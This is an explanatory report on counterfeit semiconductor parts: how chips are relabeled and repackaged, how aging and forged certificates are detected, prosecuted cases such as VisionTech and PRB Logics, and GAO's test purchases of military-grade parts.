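Personal-computer processors are a well-known case of false speed grades because, in the 1990s, the circuit board largely determined how fast they ran. A processor multiplies an external clock signal by a set factor, so a 66 MHz clock gives about 133 MHz with a multiplier of 2 and 200 MHz with a multiplier of 3. On early Pentium chips, the board set the multiplier through the chip's pins. A seller could print a higher speed on a chip, and if the silicon had enough margin to run at that speed, the computer would start and report the speed the buyer expected.

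Intel at first limited this through the package. Tom's Hardware's *Important News for Overclockers* describes a batch of 133 MHz Pentiums, coded SY022, that ignored any multiplier above 2 because Intel had left one of the multiplier pins unconnected to the die. Intel later did the same with faster models.

Intel could test a processor's speed only after packaging it. If Intel had left the pin unconnected and the die proved capable of 233 MHz, it had wasted an expensive chip on a cheap model. Tom's Hardware explained that Intel therefore didn't restrict newly released chips this way until it was making more fast chips than it could sell.

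Intel later locked the multiplier on all its processors, according to TechSpot's *Rebaged Pentium Ms show up in China*. Lenovo still tells customers that most Intel Core processors have multipliers they can't change. Moving a die into a new package could remove a limit set by an unconnected pin, because the pin is part of the package. A limit stored in the die itself remains after repackaging and relabeling.

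Intel may have had more than one reason for the lock. TechSpot says it was "supposedly" meant to stop rebadging, the trade's name for selling a processor as a faster model. Tom's Hardware called the unconnected pin "overclock protection". The Australian website Red Hill gives a similar explanation, saying buyers had learned that many chips marked 166 MHz were really faster parts, so they bought the cheap model and ran it at the higher speed. These accounts come from the trade and hobby press, not from Intel. The motives are compatible, since the lock stops both customers and dishonest sellers from using the multiplier to raise the speed.

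Rebadging had become very rare by the time TechSpot wrote, but relabeled Pentium M laptop processors were still on sale in China. They apparently came from a shipment of samples that Intel had not intended for retail sale. Intel called the problem small and reminded its suppliers that samples were not for sale. Makers sometimes leave features unlocked on samples so that customers can test them, which may have made these samples attractive to relabelers. No change to the retail product could stop relabelers from getting chips outside normal sales channels.

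Many programmable logic chips have a simpler form of built-in identity, a code they return when a tester connects to them. The code typically gives the maker, the type of part and the version. ERAI's checklist includes looking for different version numbers in a lot that should be uniform. This quick check is often useful, because programmable logic was the most frequently reported type of part in 2025, at more than 15% of ERAI's reports. The code can reveal a false part number, but it's normally the same in every chip of a type and version, so it can't distinguish a new chip from a used one. It also generally doesn't include the temperature or speed grade.

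### What die recovery reuses

Die recovery goes further than relabeling because it replaces nearly everything except the silicon. The old die gets a new lead frame, die-attach adhesive, bond wires, plastic or ceramic body, and marking. Remnants of the old bond wires may remain on the die.

According to ERAI's *Repackaging*, counterfeiters usually repackage a die to make one part look like another with a different package and pin count. The same circuit may be plentiful in one package and scarce in another, particularly after the maker has discontinued the second. A counterfeiter who moves the die into the scarce package can sell a cheap part as an expensive one.

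Most of the tests described earlier reveal little wrong with such a part, which helps explain why Olney thought it so hard to detect. A solvent wipe reveals no coating, since nobody has sanded the package. Under a microscope, the leads show no solder from an earlier board. The part passes a functional test because the circuit is the maker's own. Even opening the package may only confirm that the right die is inside. Olney's view is a specialist's judgment, not a measured detection rate, and came with no supporting example or count.

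Legitimate companies also extract and reuse dies, which shows that the work is technically feasible. i3 Electronics, an American company, offers to move dies from existing packages into new ones for customers who can't obtain an obsolete chip. According to its *Die Extraction and Reassembly*, the company removes all the old plastic from the face, edges and back of the die and prepares a flat surface on each contact for a new wire. It can also work with dies that have solder bumps instead of wires.

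Its customers buy the service for much the same reasons that others turn to brokers. The original maker's minimum charge for restarting production may be too high, and redesigning the equipment may take too long. Some customers also need a ceramic package that can survive more heat or vibration than plastic. i3 Electronics says it can repackage plentiful commercial parts and retest them to military and aerospace conditions. A counterfeiter would do the same repackaging but save the cost of retesting by skipping it, and would sell the part without disclosing the conversion.

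The company's page is advertising and gives no prices, yields or failure rates, but it does show that a specialist firm can do this work well enough to offer it for high-reliability equipment. It is unclear whether a workshop that salvages scrap boards could do it profitably. ERAI says that counterfeiters generally lack the proper tools, materials and handling procedures, and that the likely results include contaminated dies, missing or misaligned wires, and cracks in the protective layer over the circuit.

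### The memory chips at Northrop Grumman

The closest thing to a documented case of die recovery began when two circuit boards failed a functional test at the defense contractor Northrop Grumman. The boards, part of an antenna's control module, could not write to certain memory addresses at the system's normal speed. Goetz and Varma, who worked for the company, traced the fault to a memory chip from a broker that Northrop Grumman had approved as a source of hard-to-find parts.

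The company compared 15 suspect chips from the broker with one authentic chip from an authorized distributor. The leads were 12 thousandths of an inch wide on the broker's chips and 14.5 on the distributor's. X-rays showed that the broker's chips had one lead frame design in one delivery and another in a delivery three months later. Acoustic imaging found significant delamination around the second frame. The surface plastic also differed in texture and color, and infrared spectroscopy, which identifies materials by the wavelengths they absorb, gave different readings for the two sources.

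The packages contained two different dies. That alone proved little, since a maker may shrink a die during a product's life and keep selling it under the same name. But the original maker said that the larger die belonged to an earlier revision with a slightly different part number, and that the lot number on the broker's part was not in its database. The maker had produced the two types of die in 1999 and 2001.

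An outside laboratory then tested the parts electrically and identified several die configurations, but few parts failed. The boards had exposed the problem because they used the memory at full system speed, and the laboratory's test may have been less demanding. Goetz and Varma also suggested that the different lead frame could have affected performance, since the length and position of the connections change how fast signals travel. Under either explanation, a genuine chip of the wrong revision could pass an electrical test and still fail in use.

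Northrop Grumman's review board could not determine whether someone had salvaged the chips whole or repackaged them. The older dies fit both explanations, and so did the surface's unfamiliar infrared reading, which either blacktop or new molding plastic can produce. Relabeling seems the simpler explanation. Goetz and Varma reported that the die and the lead frame both came from a part about two years older than its marking. If the die and frame had been together since the factory assembled them, a counterfeiter could have coated the old package and printed a new number on it without removing the die.

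The review board also concluded that not all of the broker's parts were suspect, so a small sample could have missed the bad ones. Northrop Grumman scrapped the chips. In September 2010, US prosecutors announced the indictment of the owner and an employee of a Florida company over sales that included chips for this kind of module. The prosecution did not need to establish whether anyone had repackaged a die, and that question remained unresolved.

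### What remains inside the package

No single test finds every sign of counterfeiting, according to CALCE (2017), a University of Maryland research center. Signs of die recovery are especially scattered, because each one appears only if the counterfeiter made a mistake or took a shortcut when repackaging the die.

A name, design year or revision number on the die is the most useful evidence, because a counterfeiter can't easily change it. If it disagrees with the marking on the package, the inspector can see the mismatch without having to judge a texture by eye. The inspector may still need the maker's help, as Northrop Grumman did, because an unexpected revision number can have an innocent cause. Das reported in April 2026 that a revised standard method for decapsulation had completed its ballot in March 2025 and was awaiting release. A better procedure will make results more consistent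 between laboratories, but inspectors will still find no mismatch if the counterfeiter chose a die of the right type and revision.

Bond wires may show that a die has had an earlier package. According to i3 Electronics, ordinary die removal leaves a remnant of the old wire on the contact, and new bonds made over such remnants can be less reliable. ERAI tells inspectors to check X-rays for double bonding that appears throughout a lot and that repair wouldn't explain. A factory may rebond an occasional wire on a new chip, so one doubled bond means little, but repair is a much less likely explanation when every chip in a reel has one. A specialist process that removes the remnants, such as the one i3 Electronics advertises, would weaken this evidence.

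ERAI warns that counterfeiters may mold packages with cheap fillers and flame retardants, which change the plastic's composition. Infrared spectroscopy can detect the difference if the laboratory has a genuine part from the same period for comparison. But manufacturers also change their plastics, and a surface coating can confuse the result, as the Northrop Grumman case shows. Sampling material from deep inside the package as well as from the top would help distinguish a recoated old package from an entirely new one.

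Internal damage can reveal that a chip was used before, even when its outside looks perfect. In Celestica's second case in 2008, the part had no visible defects, and some odd bright lines in its X-ray turned out to be a harmless feature of the design. But acoustic imaging showed delamination across the area where the die was attached, and a cross-section showed cracks at the sides of the die. Warad and colleagues concluded that someone had probably removed the chip from a board without first drying it, so that trapped moisture expanded in the heat. Such damage is good evidence that a whole chip was salvaged from scrap, but it is less useful for identifying a recovered die, because the damaged package is gone and only cracks in the silicon itself would remain.

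### Signs of electrical wear

A used die's transistors have aged, and a new package can't change that. When a transistor stays switched on, electric stress slowly raises the voltage it needs to switch, which slows the circuit. The effect partly reverses when the stress stops, but most of it is permanent.

A used chip can pass a speed test because designers allow for this aging. *Learning Assisted Side Channel Delay Test for Detection of Recycled ICs* (Vakil, Niknia et al., 2020) puts the usual margin at 5 to 10%, enough to keep the chip working for an average of five to seven years. Suppose a chip's slowest internal path takes 0.93 nanoseconds when new and its designers expect that to grow to 1.00 nanosecond over its rated life. They would set the clock at 1 GHz, which allows one nanosecond per cycle. After some years of use, the path might take 0.97 nanoseconds. The chip would still pass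 at 1 GHz but would have used more than half of its margin. Wagner cites Samsung's warning that "it is not possible to project the reliability" of used parts.

Measuring the remaining margin directly is difficult because a slow chip may be old or may have been slow when it left the factory. Vakil and colleagues proposed comparing paths within the same chip. Some paths age quickly because of how their transistors work, and others hardly age at all, so the gap between the two groups should grow with use. This method needs no genuine chip for comparison, but it requires the design files and the maker's timing model, neither of which an ordinary buyer has.

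*Silicon Dating* (Williams, Lind and colleagues, 2020) describes a test that doesn't need those files. It uses static memory, or SRAM, which most processors contain. Each memory cell stores a 1 or a 0 in a pair of circuits, and small differences between their transistors determine which value the cell holds when the power comes on. In a new chip, about half the cells start as 1. If a program keeps a 0 in a cell for a long time, the wear makes that cell more likely to start as 1. In the programs the researchers tried, a bit held a 1 for only 22.7% of the running time on average, so a used chip should start up with more 1s than a new one.

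Researchers measured 18 new microcontrollers of one Texas Instruments model, turning each on 51 times. They then used high voltage and heat to age five chips, each running a different program, for 156 hours, equivalent to about five years of normal use. From these measurements they simulated 1,000 new and 1,000 used chips. A simple count of the memory cells that always started as 1 or always as 0 correctly classified 79.3% of the simulated chips as new or used. Allowing for the normal pattern of that chip's memory raised the figure to 84.1%, and knowing which program the chip had run raised it to 92.0%.

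The test was 84.1% accurate and missed about 15% of the used chips. Since the simulation had equal numbers of new and used chips, the test must have rejected about 17% of the new ones. Knowledge of the program reduced both error rates to about 8%. A buyer without that knowledge who tested 1,000 new chips would wrongly reject about 170. Requiring stronger evidence before rejecting a chip would reduce these false alarms but miss more counterfeits.

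Accuracy depended heavily on which program the chip had been running. After about five months of simulated use, accuracy without knowledge of the program was only 72.9%. For a program that filled the memory with English text, which has a more even mix of 1s and 0s, even the best version reached only 69.7%. Leaving the aged chips unpowered for six weeks, as might happen in a broker's warehouse, reduced accuracy by about seven points. The simulated population was based on one aged chip per program, so these percentages come from a promising laboratory model and not yet from a field test.

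Williams and colleagues compared their method with earlier non-destructive tests based on properties such as speed and current. They cited a correct classification rate of 19.2% for the best of these tests on recycled microcontrollers. This figure isn't directly comparable with 84.1%, because random guessing would score 50% on equal numbers of new and used chips, so the earlier work must have measured something else. It still suggests that the effects of age were hard to separate from manufacturing variation using ordinary electrical measurements.

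They also considered a counterfeiter who tried to undo the wear. Even with full access to the memory's power supply, reversing the five years of wear in their experiment would take seven days per chip, and chips with built-in voltage regulators would take far longer. They expected the delay to deter most counterfeiters, who want a profit, but not someone with ample resources and a particular target.

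Another way to look for aging is to measure a chip's electrical impedance, its resistance to alternating current, at different frequencies. In *Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis*, Safa, Mosavirik and Tajik (2023) sent signals into the power connections of 12 genuine microcontrollers of one type and 10 of another, and measured the reflections. They then aged one chip of each type for 216 hours at 5.5 volts instead of the normal 3.3. At some frequencies, the measurements for both aged chips were more than three standard deviations from the genuine average.

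This test works on chips already soldered to a board and uses a portable instrument, which would make it far more convenient than opening packages. But two aged chips are too few to establish an error rate, and the paper gives none. The instrument also took readings at 5,000 frequencies, so even a genuine chip that was not in the original group might fall outside the band at one or more of them. Only a trial on additional genuine chips would show how often that happens.

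Sensors built into the chip could measure wear much more reliably. One design compares the speeds of two small timing circuits, one that runs constantly and one that seldom runs. Williams and colleagues reported that sensors like this could identify recycled chips with more than 99% accuracy after a month of moderate use. They also wrote in 2020 that they knew of no system that included such hardware. Like fingerprints of a package's texture, built-in sensors can't help with chips that are already discontinued. According to Das, the CALCE symposia in 2024 and 2025 covered using AI to identify aged parts, so work on testing chips without sensors continues.

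All these methods detect wear from use, but a recovered die may never have been used. If a counterfeiter takes dies from unused surplus stock and puts them in a scarcer package, the dies will have no significant wear. The same is true of a new commercial chip relabeled as military grade.

### Is die recovery rare, or unseen?

There may be no publicly confirmed cases of die recovery. ERAI's 2025 report gives no separate figure for it, and no published count seems to exist. The memory chips at Northrop Grumman are the nearest documented example, but the people who examined them could not decide whether they were a case of it. Laboratories and manufacturers may know of cases they have not published. ERAI describes the typical defects of repackaged parts in some detail, which suggests that inspectors have seen such parts, but it names no case.

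Cost is the best reason to think die recovery is rare. It requires careful extraction, new packages and assembly equipment, and every damaged die reduces the profit. Sanding and re-marking a scrap chip is much cheaper, and the parts that reached BAE Systems and L-3 Communications showed that even fairly crude resurfacing could get past some defense contractors. A counterfeiter with access to an assembly line can also use rejected dies or clones instead of salvaged dies. The interviewee in SMT007 Magazine said that anyone with enough money could order 100,000 chips and send them to a packaging house that would stamp whatever the customer wanted.

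However, the absence of cases is weak evidence here, because successful die recovery would rarely lead to an investigation. Laboratories usually open a chip after something else has raised suspicion or as part of a small sample. A recovered die of the right type, in a clean new package with a plausible marking, would raise little suspicion and might pass inspection even if the package were opened. If it failed in service two years later, the customer could easily blame ordinary wear. Inspectors would catch the poor examples, with the wrong die or missing wires, but might report them only as parts with incorrect internal construction.

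Die recovery is probably uncommon in the ordinary broker trade, mainly because cheaper methods still work. This judgment rests more on economics than on observation. It would apply less to expensive chips, where the profit on each part could pay for careful assembly. A laboratory could test it by opening a random sample of unsuspected broker parts that had passed every other inspection and looking for old bond remnants beneath the new wires, but someone would have to pay to destroy apparently good chips.

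## How are certificates of conformance and test reports forged?

A scrap chip with a convincing new surface, or an old die in a new package, may pass every test a buyer can afford. Its claimed history is still false, but buyers mostly check that through documents. A chip from a broker should come with documents that trace it to the factory. For a counterfeit, somebody has to invent these documents, take them from other parts, or sign them without knowing whether they are true.

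The trade still treats forged documents as a current problem. In *When Documentation Becomes THE Risk*, published on ERAI's blog on April 28, 2026, Anne-Liese Heinichen opens with a recent case and argues that quality assurance has to cover much more than the physical product.

### What a certificate states, and who signs it

A certificate of conformance is often a single page. It gives the order number, part number, quantity and usually the maker's lot and date codes. Someone at the selling company, typically a quality manager, signs a statement that the goods meet the order. In the standard wording for US federal contracts, the seller certifies that the goods are of the specified quality, have the right part number and are in the stated quantity. The seller doesn't have to name the manufacturer or say where it got the parts, so a buyer who wants that information has to ask for it separately.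 The certificate also doesn't cover who will eventually use the goods, which AI server smugglers have misrepresented in false end-user papers.

A chain of certificates is supposed to establish a chip's origin. The manufacturer certifies a lot to an authorized distributor, the distributor certifies part of that lot to its customer, and each later seller adds a certificate and passes on copies of the earlier ones. The last buyer should be able to trace the chips from its own purchase order back to the factory. The part number, lot and date code should agree at every step, and the quantity should never increase. If a distributor certified 2,000 chips, a broker can't honestly use that certificate to sell 3,000. But each buyer sees only its own copy of a certificate and can't tell how many other buyers have one.

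The signatures also differ in how well they establish where the parts came from. The manufacturer knows that it made the chips, and an authorized distributor knows that it bought them from the manufacturer. A broker generally knows only who sold them to it, so a fourth or fifth certificate adds no information about their origin. Das concludes that every customer in the chain has to protect itself, because any participant may pass on unauthorized parts.

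### Where the chain breaks

A broker can break traceability without forging anything, by repeating what it was told or assumed. The Senate Armed Services Committee traced the suspect transistors in the Navy's helicopter night-vision equipment through five companies before they reached Texas Spectrum, the subcontractor that used them. Huajie Electronics in Shenzhen sold them to Pivotal Electronics in Britain, which sold them to E-Warehouse in California, which sold them to Thomson Broadcast in Massachusetts. Thomson sent them to Technology Conservation Group (TCG), a recycler and distributor, among 72 pounds of surplus stock that Thomson described as electronic scrap. TCG sold them to Texas Spectrum as new because, it said, they had arrived in what appeared to be their original packaging.

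TCG itself concluded that the parts were new, based on a packet and a guess. It later offered parts from the same lot to two other customers, who both rejected them because of their condition. A laboratory working for one of those customers told TCG that the parts were suspect counterfeits. TCG did not pass this on to Texas Spectrum, which already had the parts.

A seller can also use a real certificate to pass off counterfeit parts. Suppose a broker buys 100 chips from an authorized distributor and receives a valid certificate with them. The broker can sell those chips to one customer and send copies of the certificate with counterfeits to several others. If the counterfeiter has printed the same lot and date codes on the fake parts, the markings will match the paperwork.

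Some sellers will confirm whatever an order specifies. Undercover investigators from the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, ordered parts under numbers that the committee's staff had made up, and sellers in China supplied them. Any certificate of conformance for such a part would have to be false, because no manufacturer had ever made a part with that number.

### From Hong Dark to the C-27J

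The committee's best-documented supply chain runs from Hong Dark Electronic Trade, a company in Shenzhen, to the C-27J, a transport aircraft that the US Air Force was then flying in Afghanistan. The parts were the blacktopped memory chips that L-3 Communications had installed in cockpit display units.

Hong Dark picked out 18 of the chips and sent them as a sample to Global IC Trading Group, a distributor in California. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2012), a test found the 18 authentic, and Hong Dark then sold the distributor more than ten thousand. Global IC sold the chips to L-3 Display Systems, whose procedures allowed it to accept the delivery without further testing by an independent laboratory.

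| Buyer | What it had to go on | What it checked or learned |
|---|---|---|
| Global IC Trading Group | 18 chips that Hong Dark had chosen | The sample passed as authentic |
| L-3 Display Systems | The result for those 18 chips | No independent test on delivery; sent samples to a tester in late 2010, after failures rose |
| Alenia Aeronautica, which bought the displays | Finished display units | Heard from L-3 Display Systems shortly after November 2010 |
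| L-3 Integrated Systems, the prime contractor | Equipment from Alenia | Said that it learned of the problem only through the committee's inquiry |
| US Air Force | Finished aircraft | Heard from L-3 Integrated Systems on September 19, 2011 |

The committee's summary of the case describes no certificate for these chips. The test result served the same purpose, and nobody needed to forge it. The 18 chips were either genuine or counterfeits good enough to pass. Either way, the result was accurate for those chips, which Hong Dark had selected, but everyone further along the supply chain applied it to the ten thousand that followed. A larger sample would not have helped if the seller had chosen that too. If a buyer had drawn 18 chips at random from a delivery that was half counterfeit, and used a test that could recognize the counterfeits, the chance of finding none would have been about one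 in 260,000.

L-3 Display Systems sold the chips on as parts of larger products. Alenia bought displays and the Air Force bought aircraft, so any certificate they received would normally have described a display or an aircraft rather than the chips inside. The L-3 division that dealt with the Air Force said it had not heard what Display Systems knew, although both belonged to the same company.

L-3 also had earlier warnings about the source. In October 2009, L-3 Display Systems discovered another counterfeit lot from Hong Dark. About a year before the November 2011 hearing, Global IC told L-3 that a third lot also came from Hong Dark. L-3 sent that lot for testing only a few weeks before the hearing, after the committee's staff had asked about it, and the tester found those parts suspect too. The committee counted nearly 30 shipments from Hong Dark in 2009 and 2010, with more than 28,000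 parts that Global IC had sold to L-3 divisions. At the time of the hearing, L-3 knew that at least 14,000 of these parts were suspect and did not know whether the rest were. By May 2012, the Air Force estimated that Hong Dark had supplied about 84,000 suspect parts to the defense supply chain through all routes.

Few of the cases the committee learned of received this much attention. Large defense contractors and some of their test laboratories had reported about 1,800 cases of suspect parts over two years, covering more than one million parts from over 650 suppliers. By the time it reported, the committee had traced "well over 100" of these cases. More than 70% of the traced cases led back to China. Britain and Canada came next, and the committee found that companies in both had resold parts from China. It also concluded that the Chinese government had failed to act against counterfeiters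 who worked openly.

These percentages describe only the cases the committee chose to trace, and it did not claim to have chosen them at random. The larger totals cover only parts that someone had already caught. To trace parts back through their sellers, the committee's staff went through more than 100,000 pages of purchase orders, invoices, test reports and other records, and asked one company after another where it had bought its parts. An ordinary buyer can ask its own supplier, but it lacks a Senate committee's authority if the supplier declines to answer. It also may not hear what other buyers have found, since companies and agencies filed only 271 reports in 2009 and 2010 with the government's database for sharing such warnings.

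### VisionTech's certificates

The case against VisionTech Components, a broker in Clearwater, Florida, dealt more directly with the paperwork. Its customers' orders included the memory chips for Northrop Grumman's antenna boards. In September 2010 the Department of Justice announced charges against Shannon Wren, the owner, and Stephanie McCloskey, the administrator (*Owner and Employee of Florida-based Company Indicted*, 2010). Undercover agents had bought counterfeit chips from the company in June 2009 and July 2010. According to the indictment, the company issued certificates of conformance in connection with both sales, stating that it had inspected every item in the shipment and that all of them met the specifications.

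McCloskey pleaded guilty that November. According to the Department of Justice's *Administrator of Florida-based VisionTech Components, LLC Pleads Guilty* (2010), she knew that VisionTech's standard certificate had a provision "purportedly signed" by a "Quality Representative", although the company employed no engineer or other quality expert. She also knew that Wren told his staff to tell customers that the chips came from original manufacturers in Europe, while about 95% of VisionTech's suppliers were in China and Hong Kong, and that he had employees rub the leads clean with large erasers when chips arrived dirty.

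This forgery was unusual because the certificate came from the company named on it. A buyer who called VisionTech to check would have been told, truthfully, that the certificate was genuine, but the inspection behind it was fake. McCloskey described her own conduct as "willful blindness", meaning she had deliberately avoided seeing what would otherwise have been obvious. A certificate offers little protection against this, because a signer who avoids looking for problems can keep signing.

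VisionTech also used a sample much as Hong Dark did. According to the indictment, a New York company ordered 2,000 Motorola chips for the controllers of high-speed trains, and its representative warned Wren that the application was "life critical". VisionTech first sent 13 authentic chips, then in January 2009 sent the other 1,987, which were counterfeit.

Buyers caught some of these sales, but the company could afford the refunds. When a customer complained, Wren preferred to take the chips back and send others, and he issued a refund if the customer refused. Between 2007 and 2009 VisionTech refunded just over $1 million, roughly 6% of its gross receipts of about $15.8 million from counterfeit chips. It also sold to other brokers, including MVP Micro, which resold a counterfeit military-grade chip from VisionTech to an undercover agent. MVP's owner and its operations manager pleaded guilty.

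McCloskey received 38 months in prison in October 2011 and forfeited about $166,000, her salary from VisionTech. Wren had pleaded not guilty and died before trial. The Department of Justice called the case the first federal prosecution for trafficking in counterfeit integrated circuits (*Administrator of VisionTech Components, LLC Sentenced To 38 Months in Prison*, 2011).

### An edited test report

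According to the Department of Justice, in *O.C. Businessman Sentenced to 46 Months in Prison*, Rogelio Vasquez, who owned a California parts seller called PRB Logics, bought used chips that his Chinese suppliers had sanded and re-marked on his instructions. He then told a test laboratory in China to write two reports, an accurate one and a "sanitized version" that omitted the visual inspection, the permanency test and any other marking tests, which would have revealed that the chips were used or re-marked.

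Each result left in the second report could have been true, and a buyer who read it for failures might have found none. Only a buyer who knew which tests a full inspection includes would have thought to check whether any were missing.

Vasquez pleaded guilty in January 2019 to wire fraud and trafficking in counterfeit goods, including counterfeit military goods. A judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison and ordered him to pay $144,000 in restitution. He admitted that over seven years he trafficked in more than 9,000 chips with an infringement value of about $894,000. Investigators seized another 169,148 chips. Chips he sold in August 2012 passed through a subcontractor and a defense contractor into a classified Air Force weapon system.

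### Papers invented on request

The clearest recent example of invented traceability documents involves cooling fans rather than chips. Steve Kim of California sold more than $3.5 million worth of fan assemblies to the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys most of the US military's spare parts. Some were counterfeit, and others were used or surplus fans that he described as new. He made false labels for the fans, some with another company's registered trademarks.

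When the agency asked where the fans had come from, Kim gave it tracing documents that he had written himself and often signed under a false identity, according to the Department of Justice's *Man Sentenced for Selling $3.5M in Counterfeit and Substandard Electronics*. Some of the fans went into, or were meant for, a nuclear submarine, an aircraft's laser system and a surface-to-air missile system. Kim pleaded guilty in March 2024 to wire fraud and trafficking in counterfeit goods, according to the department's *East Bay Man Pleads Guilty to Selling $3.5M Counterfeit Electronics*, and was sentenced later that year to three and a half years in prison.

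The agency questioned the origin of the goods and asked for evidence, as buyers are supposed to do. But it asked the person with the most reason to lie, and he could write an answer more easily than he could find genuine fans. Asking for paperwork is a useful test only if the buyer then checks the reply with someone else.

Prosecutors made similar allegations in 2026. Four contractors pleaded not guilty on June 30 to conspiring to commit wire fraud over engine parts and generators for the same agency, according to the Department of Justice (2026), and the court set a trial for September 8. The law firm Cohen Seglias, in *Contractors Indicted for Allegedly Supplying Unauthorized Parts to the Military*, says the contractors allegedly used fake labels and false or altered documents to hide the use of unapproved aftermarket parts. The charges are unproven and involve mechanical parts, so they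 are weak evidence about chips, but they suggest that investigators still consider false documents a practical way to get goods past this buyer.

### Asking the manufacturer

A buyer can get an outside check by asking the company whose name is on the part. NQA, a certification company, says that sending a sample back to the original maker is one of the best methods when a buyer has not bought from that maker or an authorized distributor. In the helicopter case, Fairchild Semiconductor told the committee in a letter that it believed the transistors from TCG were not its devices. But it wrote in October 2011, fifteen months after Texas Spectrum had bought them.

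A maker may not reply to an ordinary buyer. If it does, it can vouch only for a sample it has examined, or confirm that it once made a lot with the number the buyer sent. Counterfeiters can copy lot numbers from real chips, so a matching number doesn't show that the buyer's parts are genuine. Asking an authorized distributor whether it sold a given lot to a given broker is a stronger check, but a yes proves only that the broker once owned parts from that lot.

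Laboratory reports are easier to protect. A buyer can hire the laboratory, draw the sample after delivery and receive the results directly. This would have prevented the two-report arrangement that Vasquez used and the 18-chip sample from Hong Dark. It costs more than accepting the seller's report, and it takes time that a buyer with a stopped production line may not have.

### The US defense rules

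Congress responded to the committee's inquiry in the defense authorization act signed on December 31, 2011. Under the rules that followed, contractors must look first to the original manufacturer, its authorized suppliers, or firms that buy only from those two. They may use other approved suppliers when a part is out of production and none of these has it in stock. A 2016 Defense Department contract clause, *Sources of Electronic Parts*, also requires contractors other than the original manufacturer or an authorized supplier to have a process for tracking parts from the original manufacturer to the government's acceptance of the product. A contractor that can't establish this history is responsible for inspecting, testing and authenticating the part, and must keep the records.

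The law also generally bars contractors from charging the government for the cost of dealing with counterfeit parts unless they meet conditions that include an approved detection system and prompt notice to the government. In 2010 the Missile Defense Agency had found suspect memory chips in the mission computers of its THAAD interceptor missiles, and the repair cost taxpayers nearly $2.7 million. The committee argued that contractors had little reason to look hard for counterfeits if they could charge the government for the consequences. The cost rule is probably the more effective part of the reform, because it gives a contractor a reason to doubt a document that looks complete.

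Falling back on testing is sensible, but it brings back all the difficulties of inspection for the parts with the worst histories. The tracking requirement is weak because a forger can supply the full set of papers that would satisfy a contractor. It also depends on an honest person reading the papers. The Department of Energy (2025) describes a seller called M.S. Hi-Tech, whose owner bribed one of the department's procurement officers between 2017 and 2020 in exchange for $969,000 in contracts. Some of the company's power transistors caught fire, causing more than $1.8 million in damage to a department facility, and were identified as suspect counterfeits.

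### Digitally signed certificates

A digital signature makes a document much harder to forge or alter. The issuer computes the signature from a secret key and the exact contents of the certificate. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if even one digit of the quantity has been changed. Requiring a valid signature from a manufacturer the buyer already knew would have been a good defense against papers like Kim's, because making up a name would not have given him the manufacturer's key.

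Digital signatures would not have prevented most of the other cases. VisionTech issued its own certificates and could have signed them with its own key. The laboratory that worked for Vasquez could have signed both versions of its report. A signature on the test report for Hong Dark's 18 chips would have been valid, but the signed report would have revealed no more about the ten thousand chips that came after than an unsigned one.

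Signed files are also easy to copy, so a broker could use a certificate for 100 chips to sell 1,000. A shared register of sales could expose this if every seller reported its sales. It would not expose a broker that sold its 100 genuine chips off the record and used their register entry to sell 100 counterfeits, because the quantities would still match. Chips discontinued years ago left the factory without any signed record.

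Das lists blockchain and unique optical labels among the topics of the 2022 and 2023 symposia on counterfeit parts. A blockchain is a shared record whose past entries are hard to change, but it doesn't prevent someone from swapping the parts an entry describes. A unique label on each part would link the part to its record, as long as nobody can copy the label or move it to another part. Most chips carry only a lot and date code, shared with thousands of others. For those chips, a signature can prove who issued the certificate, but not that the parts in the box are the ones it describes.

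## How many counterfeits does inspection catch?

A buyer who can't rely on a part's certificates has to inspect the part, and inspection can miss a counterfeit. The laboratory may examine the counterfeit and pass it, or may never examine it because it wasn't in the sample. Small trials give some idea of how often each happens, but nobody has measured how many counterfeits get past inspection across the whole trade.

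### The GAO's sixteen purchases

The best-known trial began in August 2011, when investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) posed as a company that needed military-grade parts. According to GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012), they invented an owner, employees, addresses and a website, and applied to three internet platforms where brokers sell hard-to-find components. One platform admitted them without all the documents it had asked for. Another asked for the documents and business references, which the investigators made up. The third refused them. None of the platforms contacted the references.

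The investigators then made 16 purchases, each containing several samples sold under one part number. Seven orders were for real part numbers that were obsolete or rare, five were for real part numbers with date codes later than the last year of production, and four were for part numbers that didn't exist. The real part numbers belonged to an operational amplifier, a multiplexer, a voltage regulator and a memory chip, all used in US weapon systems. Every order asked for new parts in their original packaging.

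Offers came from 396 vendors, of which 334 were in China, 25 in the United States and 37 elsewhere. For each order, the investigators chose the first of the lowest-priced vendors that gave enough information to pay. The 13 vendors chosen this way were all in China. Thirteen of the 16 payments went to Shenzhen, two to Shantou and one to Beijing. Two vendors with different names gave identical payment details, so there may have been fewer than 13 independent sellers.

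SMT Corporation tested the 12 purchases made under real part numbers and judged all 12 suspect counterfeit. The sellers had filled orders for parts with impossible date codes. The manufacturer last shipped the memory chip in 2003, but one purchase had a 2006 date code and another had a 2007 code. A voltage regulator whose manufacturer took its last orders in 2001 arrived marked 2008.

Forty vendors, again all in China, offered parts under the nonexistent numbers. Each was a real part number with the characters that specify performance changed. GAO's investigators bought from four vendors. A vendor might have overlooked the invalid characters and sent the nearest real part, although none of them asked about the number. That explanation doesn't fit a later offer, which one vendor made when the investigators requested quotes on a number that wasn't based on any real part. The investigators didn't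 buy from that vendor.

All 16 purchases were suspect or bogus, but GAO warned that its sample could not be used to estimate how common counterfeits were on these platforms. Nine of the orders were for items no honest seller could supply. Sellers could have filled the other seven with genuine parts and didn't, but the investigators had chosen among the cheapest offers. Even if they had chosen at random, all seven would have been counterfeit about 5% of the time in a market where 65% of the offers were counterfeit. The purchases are good evidence that a buyer who shops for obsolete military parts by price will probably receive counterfeits.

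### Which tests found them

SMT ran up to nine tests on each purchase, and GAO published every result. Counting how many purchases failed each test gives a rough idea of what that test can find.

| Test | Purchases tested | Purchases that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | 12 | 12 |
| Scanning electron microscope | 12 | 10 |
| Opening the package and examining the die | 12 | 9 |
| X-ray fluorescence | 12 | 6 |
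| X-ray imaging | 12 | 3 |
| Package dimensions | 12 | 1 |
| Solderability | 12 | 1 |
| Solvent wipe and scrape | 6 | 4 |
| Heated Dynasolve | 4 | 3 |

Every purchase failed visual inspection, although two years later the World Semiconductor Council described the method as usually ineffective against the counterfeits of that time. Many of the purchased parts were crude, with scratches, bent leads, tops and undersides of different colors, and, on some samples, no marking. SMT was also an experienced laboratory. GAO doesn't mention mixing in genuine parts as a control, so the trial can't show how often the same inspectors would have rejected a genuine one.

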